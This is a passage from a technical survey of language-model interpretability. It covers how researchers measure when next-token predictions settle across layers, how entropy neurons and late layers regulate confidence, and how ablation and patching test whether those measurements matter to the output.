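where $h(x)$ is the entropy in bits of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$. This equals 0.5 when $q$ is about 0.29, so another token can have up to 71 per cent of the probability when the prediction counts as settled. A stricter threshold of 0.1 bits picks layer 5.

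If the final output is uncertain, with probability spread evenly over many tokens, a flat readout from layer 1 is already close to it. The prediction then counts as settled early under a distance rule, even though the early layers may have contained no usable prediction.

It also matters whether a rule looks for the first or the last time the divergence falls below the threshold. Chen, Peng and colleagues use the smallest divergence reached so far, which they describe as a strict notion of settling. But this finds the first crossing, so a token that comes close to the final distribution at layer 10 and then moves away still counts as settled at layer 10. Using the largest divergence over all remaining layers would count a token as settled only once it stays close to the final distribution.

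For most purposes, the top-token rule identifies the layer where the model has picked its next token, and a strict last-crossing distance identifies the layer where the whole distribution has stopped changing. Entropy alone can't identify either layer because it doesn't compare a layer's prediction with the final one, but it is a useful addition because it shows whether the top token has a clear lead.

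### From four stages to early guesses

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, an influential early account, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) divided the stack of layers into four stages. They ran GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a million tokens of text. At each layer, they computed the entropy of the logit lens's prediction and its KL divergence from the final output.

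In the first stage, called detokenization, attention concentrates on the previous few tokens and joins word fragments into words and names. The second stage, feature engineering, builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. The third, prediction ensembling, begins about halfway through the layers, and many components together raise the probability of plausible tokens. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the next-token distribution narrows.

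Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and warn that their boundaries are fuzzy, that they can overlap, and that different kinds of token may progress differently. The observed lack of progress in the first half of the network also depends on the logit lens, which often decodes early layers poorly.

Under the tuned lens, the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers often replace. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In Pythia-6.9B, when the first layer's top prediction is one of the ten most common tokens, it changes by the final layer about 80 per cent of the time. When it is outside the 1,000 most common, it almost always changes.

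Some of the 20 per cent of early guesses that match the final prediction may do so by chance. The model's final predictions also include many common tokens, so guessing a common token without using the context would sometimes produce a match.

### Collecting options before choosing one

Gupta and colleagues also looked at tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU (a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D) and labelling sentences as positive or negative. They gave the models four worked examples followed by a new question, and tracked the rank of each permitted answer through the layers.

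The permitted answers usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, but the choice between them came later and was less orderly. On MMLU, the leading option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

Entropy can fall most of the way to zero before the prediction settles on one token, which matters for any rule based on entropy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 10.8 nats. Narrowing the field to four equally likely tokens lowers it to 1.39 nats, 87 per cent of the way to zero. Choosing among those four is the decision a user cares about, but it accounts for only the last 13 per cent of the fall.

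Gupta and colleagues pasted vectors from sentiment questions into multiple-choice ones, and their results support the first step of this account without relying on the lens. The experiment shows when the set of possible answers is fixed, but not when the model picks one of them, because either sentiment label counted as a success.

### Which tokens settle late

The depth at which a prediction settles varies widely with the kind of token. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer where the model's eventual prediction reached the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached it at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. Recording the last layer where the prediction rose to the top rank, instead of the first, gave qualitatively similar results.

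Part of this difference may come from the lens's default guess. If a lens ranks "the" first at layer 5 in most contexts, it will usually be right at layer 5 when the model ends up predicting "the". The prediction then appears to settle early, even if the context only began to favor "the" in much later layers. Requiring the token to stay first doesn't fully solve this, because a default guess that happens to be right can stay first too.

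Answers that span several tokens show a clearer pattern, in which later tokens reach the top rank at earlier layers. To complete "The Statue of Liberty is located in", for example, the model generates "New", "York" and "City" in separate forward passes. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The choice of next token presumably narrows as the answer grows, since few words fit after "New York".

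One-token answers became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer also reached the top at a later layer than these did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer before it can start, but they found no such gap when the model recalled a wrong fact. Word frequency could also contribute, because tokenizers tend to reserve single tokens for common names.

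As a further check, Gupta and colleagues stopped the model at an intermediate layer and compared the tuned lens's top token with the model's final choice. At layer 10, the two matched almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. Later tokens of a multi-token answer also matched more often in early layers than the first token did. This is evidence that a model could sometimes stop early, but the comparison uses the same lens as the original measurements, so it isn't an independent test of them.

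*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of token frequency with a copying task. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the same five tokens again, after which the model should repeat the target. All the tokens in a prompt are about equally common, and the researchers matched word lengths across frequency groups. The model therefore has to do the same copying whether the tokens are rare or common.

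Rare tokens still settled later in all five Pythia models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The logit lens converged on the final prediction at 61 to 72 per cent of the model's depth for common tokens and 78 to 90 per cent for rare ones. The gap was largest in the biggest model, Pythia-1.4B, at about 6.6 of its 24 layers under the logit lens and 5.0 under the tuned lens.

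The agreement between lenses is stronger evidence than usual here. The tuned lens's bias toward common tokens in early layers could make rare tokens appear to settle later than they do, but the logit lens's bias should have the opposite effect.

Bayat Makou and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the delay. Neither differences in embedding length nor the balance between attention and feed-forward blocks explained it, although late feed-forward blocks contributed slightly more for rare tokens. When they swapped internal vectors between rare and common prompts, the results suggested that the model uses the same mechanism for both. Late settling alone is therefore not good evidence that a prediction needed more reasoning.

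### Correct answers that don't reach the output

A model's internal vectors can contain the right answer while its prediction settles on the wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters could count how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score about 33 per cent, and most models scored close to that.

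Datta and colleagues then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the correct count from the internal vectors. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, even on words that weren't in their training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80 per cent. Some of the information had been lost by that point, but much of it was still there when the model answered wrongly.

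To find where the prediction went wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the last layer's attention block widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the late change came from the last feed-forward block, which widened the gap by 7.5 points. They conclude that late components suppress the correct answer, and they found a similar pattern in larger and instruction-tuned models.

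The word "suppress" is stronger than this measurement supports. The analysis covers only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the end. If the logit lens gives every digit a very low probability in the middle layers, the gap will start near zero and must grow somewhere, whether or not the correct answer was ever ahead. Plotting the two probabilities separately would show whether the correct digit's probability fell.

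Datta and colleagues do have some evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. When they copied the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a normal prompt into an altered one, the preference for the correct count fell by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. The effect is modest, but it is in the direction they predicted.

A probe also measures something different from a lens. It shows that someone with labelled examples could extract the count from the vector, whereas a settling rule concerns which token the model will output. The probe can therefore succeed at layer 5 even if the top token changes at the last layer.

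In Claude Sonnet 4.5, too, a layer's contents can differ from the token the model outputs next. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote out the numbers, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers. The readout switched to the next token only in the final few layers.

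Some such switch is built into the method. At the last layer, the average derivative is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the lens must show the model's next-token prediction there. The informative result is how late the switch comes. Before it, nothing would count as settled under a rule based on distance from the final output, even if the model had already computed how far through the count it was.

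### Settling over a chain of written reasoning

All of these depths refer to a single forward pass, which produces one token. A model that writes out its reasoning runs thousands of forward passes, and its answer can become fixed at some point in the text. That point is separate from the layer at which any one token settles. For example, the word "therefore" may settle at an early layer while the answer to the problem is still open, and the final digit of the answer may settle at a late layer even though the text determined it hundreds of tokens earlier.

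Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how answers settle as the model writes. They found that the model first explores in an uncertain phase, then changes sharply to a confident one. In the confident phase, its answers are stable and usually correct, but it often keeps writing long after reaching the right answer. Xu and colleagues use these findings to stop generation early, which saves whole tokens rather than layers.

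Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, followed individual attention heads over the same kind of text. At each step, they read scores for the answer options from each head and computed the entropy over them. "Steadfast" heads had low entropy throughout and gave the same option the highest score each time. "Wavering" heads had high entropy, with scores that were flat or kept changing.

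They then trained small sets of heads while leaving the rest of the model fixed. In Llama and Qwen models, training 30 wavering heads achieved more than 98 per cent of the performance gain from training all the parameters. Training steadfast heads helped much less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best components to tune are those that remain uncertain while the decision forms.

This finding shows where training works well, but it doesn't establish which heads determined the original answer. A steadfast head may consistently favour the wrong option or have little influence on the output. Its entropy covers only the listed options, so it isn't comparable with entropy over the whole vocabulary.

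The two axes interact. Chen, Peng and colleagues plotted how far each layer's prediction was from the final one while GPT-OSS-120B, a 36-layer open-weight model, answered a science question. The answer "13" settled only in deep layers when it first appeared, then at progressively earlier layers as the model repeated it and could copy it from the preceding text.

### Late settling as a measure of effort

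Chen, Peng and colleagues used settling depth to measure reasoning effort. They call a token "deep-thinking" if its Jensen–Shannon divergence first falls to 0.5 in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers (layers 31 to 36 in GPT-OSS-120B). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of these tokens in a response.

They tested it on eight model configurations and four sets of difficult maths and science questions, with 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with average accuracy across the groups. The mean correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best confidence measure and 0.59 for preferring shorter responses. The ratio's correlation with accuracy was negative in two combinations.

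A correlation over five group averages can be high even when individual responses vary widely, so these figures don't show how well the ratio predicts a single answer. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME 2025 maths competition, it was 0.87 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with KL divergence.

Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute the reversal to KL's asymmetry and numerical instability. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 may also have contributed, because it made the two versions select different tokens. If the final output gives one token a probability of 100 per cent, an earlier layer must give that token 61 per cent to reach a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, but only 29 per cent to reach a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5 bits.

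The ratio was useful for choosing between responses to the same question. The researchers generated 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7 per cent with this method, using about half the compute of a vote over all 48, which scored 92.7 per cent. The difference in accuracy is less than one problem in 30, so the saving in compute is the more convincing result. Selecting by the best confidence measure used a similar amount of compute and scored 87.3 per cent.

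However, this success is hard to explain if the ratio measures effort. Computing the ratio from only the first 50 tokens worked as well as using the whole response, which averaged about 6,400 tokens. In the examples that Chen, Peng and colleagues print, the model spends those opening tokens restating the problem. The ratio may instead reflect a style or an initial approach that tends to lead to correct answers.

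In one correct response to a geometry problem, 19.0 per cent of the 3,725 tokens were deep-thinking tokens, compared with 13.9 per cent of the 27,724 tokens in a wrong response to the same problem. That is about 700 deep-thinking tokens in the correct response and 3,850 in the wrong one. If each such token represents extra effort, the wrong response took more than five times as much of it, even though its ratio was lower.

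The ratio also fell when Chen, Peng and colleagues set GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning level, even though the model's accuracy rose. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at the higher level. They caution against comparing ratios between models or settings.

Differences in the ratio may also come from the mix of tokens. In the paper's plot, connecting words such as "and" settle early, while numbers and symbols after an operator settle late. A terse response full of equations will therefore have a higher ratio than a wordy one, even if both use the same reasoning. Comparing tokens of the same type and frequency would show how much of the ratio's relationship with accuracy remains.

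Chen, Peng and colleagues give a formula that applies the unembedding without the final normalisation. If their code does the same, the readout could also make a token appear to settle late when the residual vector reaches its full length only in the last layers.

### What "reasoning converges at layer n" can mean

A settling depth can support at most a statement such as "in this model, on this text, the tuned lens's top token stays the same from layer 20 onwards for half of the predictions". This is a claim about next tokens, and it becomes a claim about reasoning only if those tokens express the conclusion of an argument, which most tokens in a chain of reasoning don't.

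An average depth can also be far from where most predictions settle. If determiners settle at layer 5 and nouns at layer 20, an equal mix of the two averages 12.5, but few predictions of either kind settle near that depth. The distribution of depths, broken down by token type, is more useful than the mean. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that entropy falls in the upper layers of Qwen3. This shows that predictions narrow there on average, but it doesn't give a depth at which the narrowing is complete.

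After a prediction settles, the remaining layers can still change the model's confidence without changing its top token, and they can also contribute to later predictions. If the prediction at "is" settles at layer 20 of 32, what layers 21 to 31 write at that position can still influence every token that follows, through attention.

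## How a model changes its confidence without changing its answer

Researchers understand one way a model changes its confidence after its top token has settled, which involves the final normalisation and a few neurons in the last feed-forward block. A neuron is one of the block's internal units, with a fixed vector of output weights and an activation that depends on the input. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant. The few neurons involved, called entropy neurons, change the entropy of the prediction while leaving the ranking of tokens almost unchanged.

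### How a longer vector gives a less certain prediction

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding uses only the first. Before the entropy neuron adds its output, the vector is (3, 0). Dividing it by its length, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant and the learned gains, gives (1, 0). The unembedding multiplies the first coordinate by 4, 2 and 0 to get the logits of three tokens, and the resulting distribution has an entropy of 0.44 nats.

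The neuron now writes (0, 4), so the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5. Normalisation scales it to (0.6, 0.8). The unembedding gives the second component zero weight, so the logits are 2.4, 1.2 and 0. Their order is unchanged, but the leading token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72 and the entropy rises to 0.75 nats.

A block can make the model less confident without favouring any token by writing to a direction that the unembedding doesn't use. Normalisation gives every vector the same length, so a larger component in that direction shrinks the part of the vector that determines the logits. The effect is the same as sampling at a higher temperature, which divides all logits by a larger number.

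A neuron can also lower the entropy. If the vector is already (3, 4) and a neuron writes (0, −4), the entropy falls from 0.75 back to 0.44. A neuron that usually adds to the ignored direction can therefore sharpen a prediction by being less active than usual.

### Finding the neurons

This explanation comes from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Katz and Belinkov had speculated in 2023 that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues, who named the neurons in 2024, showed that increasing their activation changes entropy more than increasing other neurons' activation, but did not explain how.

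Stolfo and colleagues searched the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small for neurons with long output weights $w$ that affect all logits about equally. They measured the second property as

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_i\left(\frac{u_i\cdot w}{\|u_i\|\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $u_i$ is the unembedding's row for token $i$. A low value means that the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores. Long weights are a clue because weight decay penalises them during training, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful in some other way.

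They then used a singular value decomposition to rank the 768 directions of the stream by how strongly the unembedding reads them. The strength drops almost to zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. To see how much of a neuron's output goes there, they computed

$$\rho=\frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions that the unembedding reads least. With $k=12$, a neuron pointing in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. The entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively in these directions. In Llama 2 7B, with $k=40$ out of 4,096, a distinct group of last-layer neurons also wrote mostly there.

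To test whether the effect passes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. They measured the total effect by letting the normalisation factor change with the replacement, and the direct effect by holding the factor at its original value. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect.

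Fixing the factor removed about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. The mechanism is therefore common, but in some families it explains less than half of what these neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training choices contribute to this difference. Of two versions of Pythia 160M they compared, the one trained with dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, had a more pronounced set of ignored directions. This gives entropy neurons more scope to act, but it doesn't show that dropout produces them.

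They also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence without relying on normalisation. These neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. This moves the prediction towards or away from the training frequencies and can change how the tokens rank. In Pythia 410M, one such neuron moves the prediction closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which suggests that the model would otherwise predict them too often.

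### Hedging on repeated text

Neuron 2378 in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small is the clearest example of an entropy neuron at work. When a 100-token passage appears twice in a row, the model predicts the second occurrence with high confidence by copying the first. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence, next-token entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. With six-token repeats in natural text, it fell by up to 20 per cent.

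On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and limits it when the model is confidently wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging.

Much of this activity is triggered by an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one such head six layers before the neuron to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. Someone using the stepwise change would still attribute the whole entropy rise to the last feed-forward block.

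### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to work with constant normalisation factors. As a control, they fine-tuned the same GPT-2 models for just as long without removing the normalisation.

In the original, control and modified versions of GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons most strongly combined large weight norms with a uniform effect on the logits. Replacing all three activations with their averages lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed its loss by only 0.1 per cent. The effect was smaller in the control and absent in the modified model. This is strong evidence for the mechanism. It also means weights alone can't identify a working entropy neuron, since the three neurons kept their characteristic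 weights in the modified model but lost their effect.

The modified GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original value as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) To compute this error, researchers group predictions by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

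The three neurons explain only part of this overconfidence. A 3 per cent fall from 2.86 is about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the 0.33 difference. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to the modified model's level of about 2.785 nats, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the other blocks may also regulate uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

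Normalisation also limits confidence more directly, because a vector of fixed length can push the logits only so far apart. Removing the normalisation removes this limit. On unfiltered text, three sequences out of 10,000 raised the average loss of the modified GPT-2 XL to 130. Those three sequences contained characters or combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions.

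GPT-2 XL is an exception in other ways. Its entropy on filtered text was 2.396 nats in the original model, 2.381 without normalisation and 2.358 in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone lowered entropy more than fine-tuning with the removal did. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons had the opposite effect in XL, but they describe that effect as a rise in confidence, which also happened in GPT-2 Medium. The direction of the effect in XL is therefore unclear.

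### Which measurements detect an entropy neuron

In the two-coordinate example, several of the methods for assigning an entropy change to a write miss the effect entirely.

| Measurement | Entropy change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Stepwise change with the final normalisation | +0.31 |
| Stepwise change with the direct readout | 0 |
| Estimate with a fixed normalisation factor | 0 |
| First-order estimate with a varying factor | 0 |
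| Isolated-write comparison, both vectors normalised | +0.66 |

Only the stepwise change with the final normalisation gives the true value, because the direct readout and the fixed factor both leave out the rescaling. The direct readout that Tan and colleagues used therefore can't detect entropy neurons in the residual stream, however strong they are.

The first-order estimate fails for a different reason. Adding a fraction $t$ of the write gives the stream a length of $\sqrt{9+16t^2}$, which has a slope of zero at $t=0$. Because the write is perpendicular to the stream, a small fraction of it barely lengthens the stream, so an estimate based on the initial slope predicts no change. If the stream already has a component in the ignored direction, the slope is not zero and the estimate captures part of the effect.

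The isolated-write comparison has the right sign here, but its value doesn't depend on the length of the write.

### Confidence in the last few layers

Entropy neurons act at the end of the stack, but confidence can start to fall several layers earlier. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens with the final normalisation to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy stayed near chance (25 per cent) until about layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. Its calibration error rose over layers 25 to 28 and then fell from layer 28 to 31, although accuracy hardly changed. They call this fall a confidence correction phase. They also studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

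The researchers found that small changes along one direction in the residual stream improved calibration without reducing accuracy. They regard this as weak evidence that the model represents confidence in a small subspace spread over several layers. They took only one measurement per layer, so their results don't show whether attention or feed-forward blocks lower the confidence. The last feed-forward block can't be solely responsible, because confidence falls over several layers.

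A logit-lens reading leaves out everything that later layers write, so the reading at layer 28 shows that Phi-2 would be overconfident if it were cut off there. It doesn't show that the later layers of the full model are correcting an error, so the word "correction" needs some care. A tuned lens wouldn't settle the question, because training it to match the final distribution would itself remove much of the excess confidence.

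Training might produce such a fall because lowering an overconfident probability reduces the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a base model, which has had only pre-training, should have no easy reductions in loss left. Suppose a model gives an answer 70 per cent probability but is right only 60 per cent of the time. With two possible answers, the average loss is 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent reduces it to 0.673. The argument doesn't depend on which layers make the adjustment. The same paper finds that instruction tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning break this calibration, so the argument applies less well to most models in use.

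*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) nevertheless found the same rise and fall in three instruction-tuned models. It had Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B classify news articles from three datasets as real or fake. Calibration error rose and then fell in the upper layers for all nine combinations of model and dataset, but how far it fell varied. The final error was 0.016 for Llama on the LUN dataset and 0.289 for Qwen on GossipCop, a harder dataset. None of the models is newer than 2024, so the result doesn't show whether current models behave the same way.

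Singh and colleagues then tested articles that another model had rewritten in the style of particular newspapers and tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 per cent of its original value, and calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites raised calibration error by at least 0.22, while neutral and objective ones raised it by at most 0.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that the rewriting suppresses the late correction.

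Their figures suggest another explanation. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For Llama on the original LUN articles, accuracy was 0.869 and the error was 0.016, so average confidence was between 0.85 and 0.89. On the rewritten articles, accuracy averaged 0.49 and the error 0.34, so average confidence was at most about 0.82. The model was no more confident on the rewritten articles, but it was wrong far more often. At least in this case, the late layers may lower confidence by roughly the same amount whether or not the answer is right. That would improve calibration on familiar text without detecting individual mistakes.

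### GPT-2's last feed-forward block

Balogh measured how the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small changes the probability of the correct next token. The results depend on seven neurons that are active on most ordinary text. When all seven were active, the block lowered that probability by 0.020 on average. When none were active, which happened at only 206 of 204,800 positions, the block raised the probability by 0.187. Across all positions, the probability fell by about 0.010 on average. After "Abraham", the model predicts "Lincoln" from the first layer on, and the last feed-forward block slightly reduces its confidence in that prediction.

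Where all seven neurons agree, the block lowered the average probability of the correct token, but it moved that token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. This fall in probability is what one would expect from a block that hedges, though Balogh didn't measure entropy. Balogh calls the block counterproductive at these positions and suggests skipping it, but average probability is a poor measure of harm because training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability. Lowering one correct token's probability from 0.95 to 0.93 adds 0.02 nats to the loss, while raising another's from 0.01 to 0.03 removes 1.10.

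Balogh names 20 neurons in this block that handle unusual tokens, and they include at least four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied: 584, 2123, 2378 and 2910. This overlap may explain one of Balogh's puzzling results. A core group of five neurons, including 2123 and 2910, accounts for 54 per cent of the length of the block's output on unusual tokens, yet removing the whole group raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only 0.2 per cent.

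Balogh proposes that the group adds a constant offset that the stream already contains. But entropy neurons also typically make large writes to the stream that have little effect on the loss. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating three of them produced a percentage change in entropy about 30 times that in loss. Measuring entropy after removing Balogh's core group would show which explanation fits better.

### Attention heads and effective temperature

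Attention heads, as well as feed-forward neurons, affect a model's confidence. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that intervening on selected attention heads improved both calibration and accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy can improve only if some answers change, so the intervention does more than rescale confidence. The result shows that changing these heads can reduce overconfidence, but not that the heads normally have this function.

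A different approach traces confidence back to the words in the prompt. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the vector $y$ that leaves the final normalisation and separate its length from its direction $\hat y$:

$$z=W_U\,y=\beta\,\hat z,\qquad \beta=\|y\|$$

They call $\beta$ the effective inverse temperature. If the pattern $\hat z$ stays fixed, entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, by the derivation given earlier for scaled logits. Their Temperature Scope scores each input token by how far a small change in its embedding could change $\beta$:

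$$\mathrm{Influence}_t=\|\hat y^\top J_t\|,\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of input token $t$. One backward pass gives the scores for the whole prompt. When Llama-3.2-1B continued a chaotic series of numbers, the most influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the latest values. For a random walk, the model relied more on recent values.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring tokens and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and two datasets, Temperature Scope had a better average than the best older method in 9 of 12 comparisons. This shows that the method finds tokens that matter to the prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds the tokens that control confidence, because the test didn't measure entropy.

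As defined, $\beta$ also excludes the effect of entropy neurons. In the two-coordinate example, the normalised vector is (1, 0) before the write and (0.6, 0.8) after it. Both have length 1, so $\beta$ doesn't change although the entropy rises by 0.31 nats. In real models, the learned gains let $\beta$ vary somewhat, but $\beta$ still includes directions that the unembedding discards. The standard deviation of the logits would be a better measure of effective temperature. It falls from 1.63 to 0.98 in the example, and tracing it also takes only one backward pass.

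## Testing whether a measured entropy change matters to the output

The entropy change at a block doesn't show how much the output depends on that block, because it is measured in a single undisturbed forward pass. A block can lower the entropy of the running prediction by 2 nats even though the output would be the same without it, because a later block would have narrowed the prediction in the same way. Another block may barely change the entropy yet supply information that every later block relies on. To find out what the output depends on, researchers have to change something inside the model and run it again.

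Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, translation and question answering. They found little correlation between how much a layer changed during fine-tuning and whether it contained the components that mattered most to the task. They estimated importance from gradients, then checked the estimates by intervening on the top-ranked connections, which hurt performance much more than intervening on the same number of random ones. They didn't measure entropy, but their result is a reason not to assume that the layer with the largest entropy change is the most important one.

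### Four ways to intervene

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a layer | Sets both of its writes to zero | Whether the model can do without the layer | Later blocks get input unlike any they met in training |
| Ablating one block | Replaces one write with zero, an average or a value from unrelated text | Which of the layer's two blocks matters | Later blocks may compensate |
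| Patching | Replaces a vector with its value from a chosen second prompt | Whether the vector carries the difference between the prompts | The result may apply only to similar pairs of prompts |
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the block | Whether other blocks can learn to do its job | The new model may work differently |

Ablating one block at a time can show which half of a layer matters. *ShortGPT* (2024) removed parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on 100 samples from a collection of books. Removing the attention block raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, a loss increase of 0.007 nats, while removing the feed-forward block raised it to 12.35, an increase of 0.49 nats. The feed-forward block's larger effect fits the measurements in newer Llama models, where its entropy change turns negative only at the last layer. However, a higher loss can mean that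 the model became less certain or confidently wrong, so a test of entropy also needs to record the output's entropy.

The replacement value matters too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all possible values on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

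$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron is unchanged. At $\lambda=0$ its value no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $\lambda=-1.5$, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. Setting it to a dataset average of 4 gives a dose of $\lambda=0.5$, which removes only half of the signal. The two ablations could therefore give different estimates of the same neuron's importance on the same text.

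Patching avoids values the model would never produce, because the replacement comes from an actual forward pass. Gupta and colleagues used patching to find the depth at which a model fixes its set of possible answers.

### How later layers compensate

After a component is removed, later blocks receive a different residual stream, and their changed outputs often offset part of the damage, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *The Hydra Effect* on 1,209 factual prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

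A block's direct effect is what its own write adds to the logit of the model's top token, with all later blocks held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher replaces the write and lets later blocks respond. In one study that compared the two at each layer, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing the write also deprives later blocks of information.

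When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention block, a later attention block often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The feed-forward response matters for entropy because a block that lowers the top token's logit usually raises the entropy. Suppose an attention block lowers the entropy by 0.5 nats and a late feed-forward block then raises it by 0.3. If the late block writes nothing without the attention block, removing the attention block raises the output entropy by only 0.2 nats. Both measurements are correct, but the stepwise change covers only the attention block's immediate effect, while the ablation also includes the late block's response.

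McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although the layers' direct effects were close to zero. A block's small immediate effect on the prediction is therefore no evidence that the model does not need it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 counts as self-repair. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

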